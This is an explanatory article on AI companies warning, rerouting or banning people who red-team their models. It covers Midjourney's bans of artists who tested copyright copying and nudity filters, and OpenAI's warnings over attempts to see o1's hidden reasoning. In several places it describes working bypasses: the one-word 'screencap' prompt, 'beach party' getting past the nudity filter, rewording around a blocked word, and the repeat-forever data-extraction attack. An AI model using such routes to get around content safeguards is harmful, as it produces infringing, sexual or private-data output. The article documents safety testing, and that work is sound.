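# Account suspensions and warnings issued to AI researchers and red-teamers

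## How AI providers can cut off the people who test their models

AI providers, the companies that run AI models, let the public use them through accounts and can warn, restrict or shut out any account holder who breaks their rules. Some of the people they have acted against were testing whether an image generator reproduced copyrighted pictures, whether a chatbot's safeguards held, or whether a model would reveal reasoning that its provider keeps hidden. The public cases date from 2022 to 2026.

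Testers and attackers enter much the same prompts, so a company that monitors for attempts to get forbidden output will catch both, and it often cannot tell them apart from the text alone.

### Who tests, and why they need an account

*Summon a Demon and Bind It* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023) draws on interviews with 28 people who were attacking language models for their own reasons. The interviews took place in December 2022 and January 2023, weeks after ChatGPT came out, when formal teams for this work barely existed. The researchers began with the most active posters on Slack, Discord and Twitter and asked each one for further names. The interviewees' job titles included associate professor, penetration tester (someone organisations hire to break into their systems), game designer, artist, student and "inventory at a weed farm". Curiosity and fun motivated most of them, and worry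 about the technology's harms motivated some. The paper defines the activity as limit-seeking, non-malicious and manual. People with bad intentions seldom volunteer for an hour of recorded video, so "non-malicious" probably fits this community better than it fits everyone who attacks chatbots.

Artists and journalists also test models, often because of copyright concerns. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) mentions an artist who examined Midjourney's image generator for plagiarism. It also mentions the *New York Times*, which probed OpenAI's models. OpenAI described this probing as hacking when it tried to get the newspaper's lawsuit dismissed.

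Whether a tester needs an account depends on where the model runs. Meta published the weights of its Llama 2 model, the numbers produced by training that make up the model. A researcher can download them and attack a copy on a private machine, where no prompt can get an account suspended. The leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and Midjourney's image generator, run on servers the companies control. Testers need an account to use them, whether they log in directly or send requests from a program through an API (the interface that companies sell to developers).

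Switching to downloadable models does not solve the problem for most testers. Longpre and colleagues report that researchers prefer to test systems with millions of users because flaws in them matter immediately. Researchers also usually use the same account for other work, so one suspension can stop several projects. Unlike most social media posts, a chatbot's answers are visible only to the person who asked, so an outside researcher without an account has very little to study.

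### Why ordinary testing breaks the written rules

Most of this activity is called red teaming. In computer security, a red team is a group that an organisation has authorised to attack its own systems. Among AI researchers, the term no longer implies authorisation. Longpre and colleagues, for example, use it for outsiders' tests of released systems, with or without the company's explicit consent. One of the most common forms of red teaming is writing jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to produce what its safeguards are meant to block.

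A provider's usage policy lists the acceptable and forbidden uses of its models. The terms of service, the contract that every user accepts, make that policy binding, so a tester who breaks the policy also breaks the contract. The provider may then close the tester's account or go to court.

Testing a safeguard requires trying to get past it, which the policies forbid. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, 2026, prohibit using the company's services for "unsolicited safety testing" or for "circumventing our safeguards". The same list includes terrorism and weapons development. A separate clause forbids attempts to extract "protected reasoning" by getting around safeguards. The policy also permits research and "model evaluation and benchmarking" within its limits, but the line between permitted and prohibited testing is unclear. A researcher who sends a model 500 harmful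 requests and counts the refusals is running a benchmark, but is also doing safety testing that OpenAI didn't ask for. OpenAI's changelog gives no date for the testing ban, so the current wording doesn't reliably show what the rules were in earlier cases.

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), the contract for individual users, also ban bypassing "any protective measures or safety mitigations". They forbid automatically extracting output too, which is how anyone would run a test of more than a few dozen prompts.

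The other large providers have similar rules but somewhat different exceptions. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* bans jailbreaking "without prior authorization", so permission is at least possible. It also allows security research on systems that the user owns or has permission to test. That exception covers someone who uses Claude, Anthropic's model, to examine their own website, but not someone who is testing Claude itself. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* bans circumventing safety filters, although Google announced in *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* that it may make exceptions for certain educational, artistic, journalistic and academic uses.

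In 2024 Longpre and colleagues found that the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta and Midjourney all prohibited much of the published research on model flaws. They accepted that the companies wrote these terms to deter malicious users, and that the hard part of any remedy is telling a legitimate researcher from an attacker. They also noted that enforcement at OpenAI was often lax. Most testers who broke the rules could therefore expect no penalty, but a few lost their accounts, and no one could predict which ones. Longpre and colleagues knew of suspensions at four companies. They reported that some researchers responded by waiting to see what others got away with, or by choosing milder attacks to study.

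*The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) described the same barrier in the terms governing many prominent AI tools, and added that some researchers had been told to redact parts of their findings. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) still asks providers to promise that legitimate testing will not lead to "account suspensions or access revocation".

### From the first flag to the final decision

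OpenAI publishes enough about its procedure to follow it from start to finish. The steps below are in their usual order, but OpenAI does not promise to take them one at a time.

Enforcement starts when a provider flags a user's activity. According to OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* page, the company scans activity with classifiers (programs that label content as a likely violation), reasoning models, blocklists, and hash-matching, which compares files with the digital fingerprints of known illegal ones. Other people can also report a user. Staff "may review" what the systems flag. OpenAI went further in an April post, *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), writing that trained reviewers assess flagged accounts in context because automated systems can miss intent or nuance. A red-teamer would want a reviewer to consider context. But the post deals mainly with threats of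 violence, and the general page does not guarantee human review.

A blocked answer differs from a flag that leads to punishment. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* tells users that a notice of extra checks does not by itself mean they have broken a rule, and Anthropic's policy contains a similar assurance.

The next step is a warning, usually by email. In mid-November 2026, OpenAI's help page on warnings, suspensions and closures listed three kinds of cause: harmful content, misuse of the platform, and any attempt to bypass "safety filters, content restrictions, or other safeguards". Misuse includes "abnormal usage", which could cover a large batch of test prompts, and the third cause closely describes red teaming. The account stays open after a warning, and the user can contest it through a link in the email. Further violations may lead to restrictions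 or permanent closure.

For cybersecurity work, OpenAI has used a milder measure, rerouting, in which the account stays open but a weaker model answers. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* page, automated monitors in Codex, its coding tool, looked for signs of suspicious activity and sent high-risk requests to GPT-5.2 instead of the newer GPT-5.3-Codex. Users could regain access to the stronger model by verifying their identity under a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber. OpenAI acknowledged that the monitors would sometimes flag legitimate work, and planned to switch in most cases from judging whole accounts to judging single requests. By June 2026, its help page described a notice offering some flagged users the option to wait for the extra check or "retry with a faster model" that might be less capable.

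Developers who use the API face a harsher restriction. Under OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, a customer whose traffic passes certain thresholds of suspicious activity can lose access to the most cyber-capable models for seven days, during which each request to them returns an error. If the customer has not given each end user a separate identifier, the whole organisation can lose access because of one person. This could happen to a university laboratory or a security firm where many people share an account. OpenAI again concedes that its systems may flag legitimate security research.

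The next step is loss of the account. The November help page distinguishes temporary safety suspensions, which end after a set time, from permanent closures. Grounds for closure include "circumventing security controls" and repeated violations after a warning. OpenAI sends warnings only "for some policy violations", so a user can lose an account without warning under the company's own procedure. OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals* describes bans as a response to "egregious behavior" in a very limited set of circumstances. A ban may also extend to the person's other accounts.

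OpenAI's wording changed during 2026, which matters when reading older reports. In June, a separate help page explained why OpenAI had "deactivated" an account, and users' complaints from that time mostly use the same word. The November page combines that material with the guidance on warnings and uses "closure" instead, keeping "deactivated" for people who fail to complete an identity or age check. It also adds that discussing a sensitive topic does not by itself mean permanent closure. The rule on safeguards has changed less. In July, OpenAI's *Why Did I Receive a Warning About My Account?* already listed attempts to circumvent safety filters as a cause, along with exploiting vulnerabilities "to generate disallowed content".

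A user who thinks OpenAI has made a mistake can appeal through the link in the notice or through an online form, giving account numbers and an explanation. OpenAI reverses its action if the appeal succeeds, but warns that asking for a review guarantees nothing. It says on its page about the UK Online Safety Act that it aims to finish reviews within ten business days. Few figures are available on how often appeals succeed.

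Some appeals end in a final refusal. In *Account Deactivated*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user quoted a July 2026 reply in which the company upheld its decision "to issue a warning" and refused to consider further requests, although, according to the post, the account had been fully deactivated. In *API Organization Deactivated Without Prior Warning*, a developer in Kazakhstan described losing access on March 30, 2026, and receiving a final refusal in less than a day without ever learning which rule was at issue. After that, users are mostly left with private arbitration, which the Terms of Use require for most disputes with individual users, at least outside Europe. The terms also cap OpenAI's liability at $100 or the past year's payments for the service, whichever is greater.

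Anthropic and Google follow much the same sequence. Anthropic warns API customers when violations across the whole account reach certain thresholds, according to its *Safeguards warnings and appeal* page, and a banned user must log in with the banned account to reach the appeal form. Google counts prompt injections (instructions that trick a model into ignoring its rules) as a sign of misuse, according to its explanation of how it enforces its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*. Repeated violations can lead to restrictions on a person's entire Google account, which for many people includes email.

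### What counts as a case, and how good the evidence is

From here on, a case means that a provider restricted, or threatened to restrict, the access of someone who was testing a model or its safeguards. The tester can be a professor or a bored teenager. The action can be a warning, rerouting, a suspension, a ban, or the withdrawal of early access to an unreleased model. A refused prompt does not count, and neither does a mistaken ban on an ordinary customer. This excludes the developer in Kazakhstan, who was building software, according to the post.

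This definition can be hard to apply. Often the only evidence that someone was testing a model is that they said so afterwards, and someone caught misusing a model has good reason to say the same. It can also be unclear whether the test led to the penalty, because providers don't always name a specific violation in their notices.

The evidence varies in strength. The strongest is a message or statement from the provider that a news outlet has reported. It shows that the company acted and what reason it gave, though the reason may be incomplete or wrong. A named person's own account is weaker. That person has a reputation to lose, can answer questions and may publish screenshots of the notice, but knows only one side of the story and may have left out the prompts that led to the warning or suspension. Anonymous or pseudonymous self-reports, such as the two forum posts about final refusals,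 are the weakest. The posts quote or describe messages that could plausibly have come from OpenAI, but readers cannot check what the account holder had been doing before the messages arrived.

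## Midjourney's bans of people who tested its image generator

Midjourney sells subscriptions to a model that generates images from written descriptions. At the time of the bans described here, subscriptions cost between $10 and $120 a month, and subscribers could use the model through the chat service Discord, where the company ran a server with about 17 million members. Longpre and colleagues thought Midjourney had suspended researchers more often than any other provider.

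Midjourney's written procedure is much less detailed than OpenAI's. Heidorn's *Full History of the Midjourney Terms of Service* reproduces the terms that took effect in August 2022. They let the company ban anyone "at any time, and for any reason", rule out refunds for the current billing period, and mention neither warnings nor appeals. A rule headed "Banhammer" includes the sentence "We are not a democracy." All of this is still true of Midjourney's *Terms of Service* (2026), dated May 27.

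### Reid Southen and the film frames

Reid Southen is a concept artist who designs the look of film characters and scenes. His credits include *The Hunger Games*, *The Matrix Resurrections* and *Blue Beetle*. On December 21, 2023, Midjourney released an early test version, or "alpha", of the sixth generation of its model. Someone then sent Southen a post with a picture of the Joker from the 2019 film that a user had made with the new version. Southen laid the picture over the matching frame of the film and found the two almost identical, he recalled in a June 2025 interview with Plunkett in *Disney's Big AI Lawsuit Includes Some Very Damning Images*. He had seen image generators reproduce the *Mona Lisa* and a few other famous pictures, but never recent entertainment, so he opened an account to see what else the model would produce.

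The prompts were short. The Decoder's *Midjourney's v6 model draws close to copyright infringement with movie scene images* (2023) printed the one used for the Joker picture, which consists of the actor's name, the film's title and year, and phrases such as "movie scene". The Decoder's reporter tried the same kind of prompt for *The Lord of the Rings* and got several Gandalfs, two of them close to the original. DailyAI reproduced a December 22 post in which Southen showed near-copies of Thanos, the villain of two Avengers films, and wrote that this "only took 15 minutes".

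Midjourney banned Southen almost at once. By December 23 The Decoder had reported the ban, his removal from the company's Discord server, and his complaint that images had disappeared from his account. Southen told VentureBeat in March 2024 that the ban came within eight hours of his investigation and first posts, but in the 2025 interview he said 12. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, wrote in his newsletter a day after the tests that Midjourney had revoked Southen's privileges and wiped his history "before the day was done". All three accounts come from Southen or from Marcus, who was about to become his co-author, but they agree that the ban took less than a day.

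Southen says Midjourney never told him why it banned him. Xfire's *Midjourney criticized on social media after concerns were raised about potential infringement* describes the ban as a penalty for an alleged breach of the terms, but reports that the company did not fully disclose what the breach was.

Southen opened a new account and posted more results, and Midjourney banned that one too. He had been banned three times by the time he and Marcus published their findings in January 2024. He told VentureBeat that the bans had cost him nearly $300, and Midjourney refunded none of the subscription fees. Months later, by his account, the company's chief executive, David Holz, offered him $100 to read books about an AI utopia.

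Southen's first tests and the first ban took place in December 2023. By every account, Midjourney changed its terms that month too. The affair is easy to misdate to 2024 because the long article came out that January and the safe harbor proposal, which Southen co-signed, followed in March.

### How little a prompt had to say

Marcus contacted Southen soon after the first posts, and the two worked together through the rest of December. They published the results in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* as a guest article, *Generative AI Has a Visual Plagiarism Problem*. Southen devised the investigation and produced all the images, while Marcus wrote the first draft and helped guide some of the experiments. Southen worked into the early morning because he thought Midjourney might withdraw the alpha after the holidays.

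They began with prompts that named a film, such as *Avengers: Infinity War*, and got images nearly identical to shots from it. This also worked for other films, video games and the Simpsons. These results showed that the model could copy, but a company could answer that the user had asked for a copy. The more important question was whether users could get a copy without meaning to.

Marcus and Southen borrowed an idea from the *New York Times* lawsuit against OpenAI. The newspaper had got OpenAI's model to produce near-verbatim passages from its articles by entering only the opening words of a story, without mentioning the *Times*. Marcus and Southen similarly wrote prompts that named neither a film nor a character. Midjourney still produced recognisable images of Darth Vader, Luke Skywalker and the Mandalorian, as well as images of well-known video game characters.

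They then tried to get whole film frames with as little instruction as possible. In the end, the single word "screencap" (short for "screen capture") was enough, apart from routine settings. It names no film, actor or character, yet it produced pictures that closely resembled frames from various films. One image from these experiments turned out to match a photograph of a Hot Toys collectible figure rather than a film frame. They expected Midjourney to block the word immediately.

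In two weeks they collected hundreds of examples of recognisable characters. Southen found the copies from *Dune* and the game *The Last of Us Part II* the most damning, because the same prompt gave almost the same composition each time. An image generator normally returns a different picture each time, and Southen said he would expect such repetition only if the user had uploaded the picture first. The Decoder suggested the cause was overfitting, in which a model trains so often on the same data that it reproduces an example instead of generalising from it.

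Marcus and Southen also tested DALL-E 3, OpenAI's image generator, through Microsoft's Bing. It also produced trademarked characters that the prompts had not named, including many from the prompt "animated toys". They report no ban from either company, but they saw signs that OpenAI was blocking individual requests as people publicised them. One user got pictures of the robot C-3PO from a prompt, then got a refusal when later using the same words.

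Marcus and Southen point out that these experiments are existence proofs, which show that copying happens but not how often. Southen was hunting for copies, and the article shows the ones he found but gives no count of the prompts that produced nothing of interest, so readers can't use it to estimate how likely an ordinary subscriber is to receive a film frame by accident. The basic finding is still solid, because other people reproduced it within two days with different characters and in other languages. Marcus noted that a journalist at the technology site Tom's Hardware had also replicated the gist.

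The authors concluded from the images that Midjourney had almost certainly trained on copyrighted material, though they did not know whether it had licences for any of it. Holz had told a *Forbes* interviewer that the company had not sought consent from living artists or for work still under copyright, explaining that there was no way to trace the origin of a hundred million images.

### The clause about trying to infringe

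Midjourney changed its terms around the time of the first ban. According to Marcus and Southen, the company "apparently" inserted a new clause just before Christmas. The clause forbids using the service to "try to violate the intellectual property rights of others" and lists legal action and a permanent ban among the penalties. Southen complained that Midjourney had not told its users about the change. He told VentureBeat that the company wanted to shift the blame for infringing images onto them.

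Some coverage mistook older text in Midjourney's terms for new text. On December 26 The Decoder presented as new a warning that if a user knowingly infringes someone's rights and this costs Midjourney money, "we're going to come find You" and collect it. Almost the same sentence is in the terms of August 2022, more than a year earlier. The new text made attempted infringement grounds for a ban, whether or not it cost the company anything.

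Under a strict reading of the clause, a tester who enters a film's title to see whether the model will copy a frame could be "trying" to infringe, even if the only purpose is to publish the comparison. Marcus and Southen thought the clause might discourage or even rule out red teaming, which several large AI companies had promised to support in agreements with the White House in 2023. But the clause is hard to apply to their best evidence, because a subscriber who types "screencap" and receives a film frame has hardly tried to violate anything. This defense is weaker for a researcher who repeats the prompt knowing what it will produce.

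It is less certain that Midjourney wrote the clause in response to Southen. He said the change came overnight, after the ban, and Xfire reported that it followed within 48 hours of his first posts. But Open Terms Archive (2023), a project that records changes to companies' terms, lists a revision of Midjourney's terms dated December 21, the day the alpha came out and a day before the Thanos post. The revision's summary mentions new subscription plans and the end of free trials, but not intellectual property. If the infringement clause was part of that revision, Midjourney had probably prepared it before Southen posted anything, perhaps because it knew what the new model could do. If the clause came in a separate revision a day or two later, Southen's account of the sequence is right.

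The clause was still in the terms in May 2026, but Midjourney had replaced the "come find You" warning with a more conventional promise by the user to cover the company's losses from third-party claims.

### Tim Boucher and the beach pictures

Tim Boucher, a writer in Canada and former content moderator, had used AI to write and illustrate more than a hundred short books. While making pictures of a "dystopian resort" for one of them in Midjourney's version 6 alpha, he got a nude he had not asked for. Midjourney prohibits adult content and aims to keep its images suitable for a PG-13 audience. In *Nudes & Near Nudes in Midjourney v6 Alpha*, Boucher (2024) admitted that he then "ruthlessly exploited" what he had found, "for science". He steered later prompts toward similar results and published 104 of the pictures on the blogging site Medium on January 15.

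Boucher wrote that he was "wary of getting banned" and had avoided explicit language for that reason. He also described what seemed to be a new safeguard. When the system flagged a finished image as unsafe, it cancelled the job and displayed a notice that this would not affect his account. He saw that notice "many, many times", but some of the nudity still got through.

Boucher did not first report the problem privately, the usual practice in computer security. He explained why in *Midjourney Banning AI Researchers* and a longer post on the same site. The company's only email address was for billing. When he had written to it before about bugs and privacy, the standard reply directed him to post in the Discord server, in front of millions of people. He could not tell employees from volunteer moderators there, and he expected staff to ignore him and other users to attack him, so he published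 the discovery on a blog that he said almost nobody read.

Nothing happened for two weeks. On February 1, 2024, the technology site The Debrief published an article about the problem, which Boucher had helped with. The site had run its own tests the day before and found that the prompt "beach party" alone could produce nudity. When Boucher woke up on February 2, he found that Midjourney had banned him.

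In the two-sentence notice Boucher published, Midjourney told him he had been blocked from accessing the service and asked him to review its moderation guidelines. He refused to click the "Acknowledge" button below the text. The notice cited no image, prompt or rule and offered no appeal. Boucher wrote to Midjourney's billing address to ask for a refund and copies of the pictures he had made for his books. He also requested, under Canadian privacy law, the data Midjourney held on him and the reason for the ban. He had received no answer when The Debrief published *Whistleblower Who Exposed Midjourney’s Nude Image Generation Banned From Platform* days later.

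In *Midjourney wants people to flag inappropriate AI art*, Thalen reported Boucher's statement that the company had permanently deleted his account. The notice mentions only blocked access, so it is unclear whether Midjourney erased anything. Either way, Boucher could no longer reach his earlier work, which belonged to him under Midjourney's terms.

Thalen's article appeared in the Daily Dot, which had opened its own account to check the claim. Prompts such as "beach party photos" passed the filters and produced several realistic pictures of topless women. Tests by two news outlets therefore support Boucher's own, and the Daily Dot's test showed that the flaw remained after the ban. Boucher said he would have accepted the ban if Midjourney had then repaired the filter. However, a few days is not long to repair a model, and the company may have been working on it.

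### Earlier bans over pictures of politicians

Justin T. Brown, a video editor and political satirist in Los Angeles, made a series of fake photographs called "AI will revolutionize the blackmail industry", which showed Donald Trump, Barack Obama, Joe Biden and other politicians cheating on their wives. He told PetaPixel (*Artist Banned by Midjourney Over Fake ‘Photos’ of Cheating Politicians*, 2023) that the pictures had taken a little over an hour, and that the project had to be a threat to show how real the threat was.

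The pictures lay unused for months. When Brown posted them to the Midjourney section of Reddit, they gained some attention, and the moderators removed them. Within two days, Midjourney banned him. He got a message that he was blocked, but it gave no direct reason.

Thalen dates this case to July 2023 and writes that Midjourney banned the user for violating its policies. Both details are doubtful. Dupré's *Guy Banned by Midjourney for Generating Images of Politicians Cheating* embeds Brown's May 26, 2023 post announcing his ban. Brown says Midjourney gave no explanation, and Thalen quotes no statement from the company.

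Brown is a borderline case because he wanted to demonstrate a danger, not to measure how well a filter worked. But his post about the ban did include a finding about Midjourney's safeguards, which he said users could get around "with creative prompting or repeated requests". The case for leniency is weaker for Brown than for Southen because Brown's demonstration did some harm. He never presented the images as real, but he knew that other people had shared them out of context. Dupré thought this justified a rule without exceptions. Brown said he would rather have kept his account, but that the ban might at least mean some accountability for people who generate harmful content with bad intent.

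Two months earlier, Midjourney had apparently banned Eliot Higgins, the founder of the investigative journalism group Bellingcat. In March 2023, when an indictment of Trump seemed close, Higgins used the generator to make images of the former president being arrested, spending time in jail, and escaping to eat hamburgers. He shared 50 images on Twitter, where they spread widely, and some people took them for photographs. BuzzFeed News, relying on Higgins's account, reported that Midjourney then appeared to have banned him and had not immediately replied to its questions. The Washington Examiner reported that the ban came within 24 hours.

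Higgins was exploring the model more than testing it. He told BuzzFeed News that he had been trying prompts "to see what's possible" and had not intended "any clever criticism". He held no grudge against the company and suspected he had pushed his luck.

Midjourney also blocked the word "arrested" after his pictures spread. The Verge found the block easy to get around. A request for Trump "being arrested" failed, but a request for Trump in handcuffs surrounded by police produced the same kind of picture.

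### Retaliation or enforcement

Marcus described Southen's ban as retaliation and saw "consciousness of guilt" in it. Southen told Xfire that plenty of other people were posting Midjourney pictures of other companies' characters, and that Midjourney had singled him out because he criticised it. Boucher drew a similar conclusion from his own case and Brown's.

The timing suggests that publicity set off the bans. Boucher's 104 pictures were online under his own name for more than two weeks, along with an explanation of how he had made them, and Midjourney acted only after a news site wrote about them. Brown's pictures had been in the company's system for months. Routine monitoring would more likely have caught the men when they made the images. More probably, somebody at Midjourney saw the Reddit post and the article and then looked up the accounts.

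That does not yet show that Midjourney wanted to punish critics. A company can learn of a violation from the press and enforce its rules in good faith, and a fake photograph does more damage after thousands of people have seen it. Higgins had not criticised Midjourney, but he lost his account just as fast. His case is consistent with a company removing people who bring it unwelcome attention, whatever their opinion of it.

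Midjourney may have acted against Boucher because of new nude images rather than the article about them. He wrote that he subscribed again that month only to help The Debrief with its article, and The Debrief ran its tests with his support on January 31. Neither Boucher nor The Debrief makes clear whose account the tests used.

Rule-breaking explains some people's bans better than others', and it explains much of Boucher's. The terms prohibited adult content, and the community guidelines asked users who got such pictures by accident to delete them at once. Boucher made more and published them. He conceded that he had broken the guideline on nudity, but argued that its detailed wording was only a note. He also argued that his pictures were neither shocking nor disturbing, which is how the binding terms describe what users should avoid, but the same rule in those terms begins with "No adult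 content".

It is harder to say which rule Brown broke. The 2026 terms forbid deceiving anyone with the images and misleading people about their source, but the August 2022 version contains neither rule. It does prohibit "inherently disrespectful" images, which would cover most political satire.

Southen's replacement accounts broke a plain rule however he used them, because Midjourney's August 2022 terms and its 2026 terms both allow each person only one account. His original ban is harder to explain by the terms, and of all these bans it best supports the charge of retaliation. Before the December clause, the closest rule was a warning against knowingly infringing someone's rights in a way that cost Midjourney money, and no one has reported that his pictures had cost the company anything by the day he was banned. He was also using an alpha version that, he said, Midjourney had released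 for people to test.

The loss of Southen's image history is weaker evidence of suppression than Marcus supposed. Boucher also lost access to his old pictures, including those that broke no rule, which suggests that any Midjourney ban cut users off from their work. Southen had already posted many of his results and made a video of the experiments, so a deletion could not have suppressed them, though losing the history did stop him from going back to check a prompt.

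Southen said Midjourney took no action against users who posted equally close copies of film frames and praised the new model. He may well be right, since The Decoder describes many users sharing such images. But showing that Midjourney singled out critics would require comparing its treatment of the two groups, and nobody has published that comparison.

None of the coverage includes an explanation from Midjourney, though a single sentence could have settled much of this. The Decoder noted that the company had not responded to the criticism. The Daily Dot got no reply before publication, and The Debrief got none after the ban. Midjourney was under no contractual pressure to explain itself, because its terms let it ban people for any reason and made contesting a ban impractical. Anyone who did so had to go to arbitration in Santa Clara County, California, and pay their own lawyers, which makes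 no financial sense for a loss of $300.

Midjourney is not known to have restored access to any of the four. Southen, the only one with a later interview on record, said in June 2025 that Midjourney had banned him three times and had not refunded him.

### The film studios' lawsuit

Southen had hoped that the studios would notice. On June 11, 2025, Disney, Universal and several of their subsidiaries sued Midjourney for direct and secondary copyright infringement, according to Brooklyn Law School's *When AI Draws Batman*. They allege that Midjourney copied their works itself and is also liable for copying by its users. Plunkett recognised much of the evidence, since the complaint pairs Midjourney images with film frames, as Southen had done. He also found that letters between Disney and Midjourney cited the report by Marcus and Southen several times. Southen is not a party to the case.

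The experiments are relevant to both claims. The near-copies are evidence that the films were in the training data, and the one-word prompt, "screencap", bears on who is responsible for the output. The Decoder had predicted in 2023 that Midjourney would compare its generator to Photoshop, which people can use lawfully or unlawfully. That comparison is easier to defend when the user names a film than when the user types only "screencap".

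In August 2026 Midjourney was trying to narrow the case, relying on a March Supreme Court ruling that limits the secondary liability of internet service providers. The studios replied that the ruling still allows claims against a company that intentionally promotes infringement, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*. In July, Grant (2026) reported in *Midjourney strikes back* that Midjourney was also demanding that Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. disclose evidence of how they use AI themselves.

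According to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol under which Midjourney must copy all image* (2026), Magistrate Judge A. Joel Richlin approved an agreement between the two sides on September 29, 2026, on how to examine the training data, whose contents Marcus and Southen could only infer. Midjourney must copy all the images and video it used to train versions 4 through 8 into cloud storage that the studios' lawyers control. This includes the data for version 6, the model Southen was testing when he lost his account.

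## OpenAI's warnings over attempts to see o1's hidden reasoning

In September 2024, OpenAI began warning people who tried to read the hidden reasoning of its new model, o1. In December 2023, ChatGPT had begun flagging a type of prompt that researchers had used to make the model reproduce its training data. In both cases, users were trying to get text that OpenAI did not want them to see.

### A prompt that exposed training data

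Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), from Google DeepMind and five universities, had described their attack in November in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*. They studied how much training data an attacker could extract from a model without already knowing what the data contained. Existing techniques worked on models that had not been further trained to behave as chatbots, and the team extracted gigabytes of text from some of the open ones. For ChatGPT, they developed a new attack that made the model stop responding like a chatbot and emit training data at 150 times the normal rate. They concluded that the alignment methods of the time did not erase what a model had memorised.

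The few megabytes of data extracted from ChatGPT included a lot of personal information about ordinary people, according to 404 Media's *Asking ChatGPT to Repeat Words ‘Forever’ Is Now a Terms of Service Violation*. 404 Media also found that ChatGPT now flagged prompts asking it to repeat words forever as violations of the terms of service and the content policy. In a similar test described in Neowin's *Asking ChatGPT to repeat a word may now be a violation of its terms*, the reporter got a notice that the request "may violate our content policy or terms of service", but found no explicit ban in the terms.

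OpenAI had good reason to block prompts that could reveal strangers' phone numbers. But blocking a prompt does not remove the numbers from the model, and makes it harder for outsiders to check whether the company has fixed the leak. Neither outlet mentions a user who lost access over these prompts.

### What o1 showed and what it kept back

OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of o1, on September 12, 2024, along with a smaller model, o1-mini. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) explains that o1 writes out a "chain of thought" before it answers, in which it breaks the problem into steps, catches mistakes and changes its approach when one fails. OpenAI taught it to do this through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam for the best American high school students, o1 solved 74 percent of the problems with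 one try at each, compared with 12 percent for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-4o.

ChatGPT users saw a model-written summary of the chain of thought, not the chain of thought itself. Developers using the API got less. *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models* (Willison, 2024) pointed out that OpenAI billed them for the reasoning but left it out of the response. The billed reasoning could be long, since OpenAI suggested a budget of around 25,000 tokens (word fragments, the unit companies charge by) for prompts that benefited from reasoning.

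### The emails

Within days, people who had tried to see the raw reasoning were posting emails from OpenAI. PC Gamer, following a report by Ars Technica, printed the main passage. It begins "Please halt this activity" and asks the user to comply with the terms of use and usage policies. Further violations could lead to "loss of access to GPT-4o with Reasoning". Lodhi's *OpenAI Threatens People Who Try to Probe New ChatGPT Models* gives this as the company's internal name for o1. OpenAI was therefore threatening to remove access to the new model, and the passage does not mention closing the account.

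One recipient was Marco Figueroa, who worked on Mozilla's AI bug bounty programme, which pays people for reporting flaws in models. He wrote on Twitter that he had been too absorbed in red teaming to notice the email, which had arrived the day before "after all my jailbreaks". He said he was now "on the get banned list" and added, "OpenAI, we are researching for good!" Of the people who reported warnings, he is the clearest example of a tester whom a provider penalised for testing. But neither PC Gamer nor Lodhi reproduces his prompts, so it is unclear whether OpenAI objected to his jailbreaks in general or only to attempts to reveal the reasoning.

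Others said they had done much less. A pseudonymous Twitter user called thebes posted on September 13 about getting "the scary letter" after any mention of "reasoning trace" in a prompt. Lodhi adds that Dyusha Gritsevskiy got the email after using "internal reasoning", and that OpenAI flagged Lukas Bogacz's account over "reasoning trace". Riley Goodside, a prompt engineer at the data company Scale AI, got a policy-violation notice inside the chat after telling the model *not* to say anything about its reasoning trace.

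The emails are well attested, because several people, most of them using their own names, reported them within the same few days. What triggered them is much less certain, since only the recipients have described it. Neither article quotes OpenAI on the warnings. Both rely on its launch post, which explains why the company hides the reasoning but does not mention penalties for asking about it.

### Whether certain words were enough

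PC Gamer called Goodside's notice "pretty concrete evidence" that OpenAI had banned certain phrases regardless of context. The notice is good evidence that the system did not account for Goodside's intent, because Goodside had told the model not to discuss its reasoning, which is the opposite of trying to extract it.

A list of forbidden phrases would make that mistake, but so might a classifier that had learned to recognise requests for reasoning, if it reacted to the subject and missed the word "not". In *New reasoning models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum from the launch period, users also wondered whether a separate program was scanning the prompts or o1 itself was refusing under a broadly worded policy. OpenAI's later description of its monitoring doesn't settle which kind of system was responsible, because it includes both blocklists and classifiers.

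The forum users also ran informal tests. One found that the API rejected every direct question about how o1 had reasoned, however it was worded. Another user asked GPT-4o a similar question and got an answer, which suggests that the restriction applied only to the new models. But o1 also rejected prompts that had nothing to do with reasoning. One person got a violation notice after pasting a large piece of C++ code into a conversation about music theory.

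A later thread, *Your prompt was flagged as potentially violating our usage policy*, further complicates the keyword theory. A developer copied a prompt from OpenAI's documentation, and o1-mini rejected it. Another forum member blamed the prompt's instruction to "supply your reasoning" at the beginning and end of the answer, but then got a normal response to the same prompt in ChatGPT's version of o1-mini. The developer found that even "hello" failed on the old account, while a newly registered account worked. The account's history or status seems to have mattered more than the prompt's wording. The case shows how easily a user could blame a phrase for a problem with the account, though it doesn't refute thebes, who used a different phrase in a different product some time earlier.

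Finding out whether "reasoning trace" was enough would require sending otherwise identical prompts with and without the phrase, many times, from accounts with no history of jailbreaks. Neither article describes such a test. People who typed the phrase and got an ordinary answer also had little reason to post about it. The test would have been risky because each flag might count against the tester's account, and a member of the later thread warned that even trying to verify other people's reports could do so.

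The evidence suggests that in the first days after the launch, OpenAI's system reacted to the subject of hidden reasoning without reliably accounting for the user's purpose. It probably responded to particular phrases, but nobody outside the company could tell whether it used a list of them.

### Why OpenAI hides the reasoning

OpenAI's launch post lists user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the chain of thought as reasons for hiding it. The post doesn't elaborate on user experience, but presumably most people would struggle to find the answer among pages of false starts.

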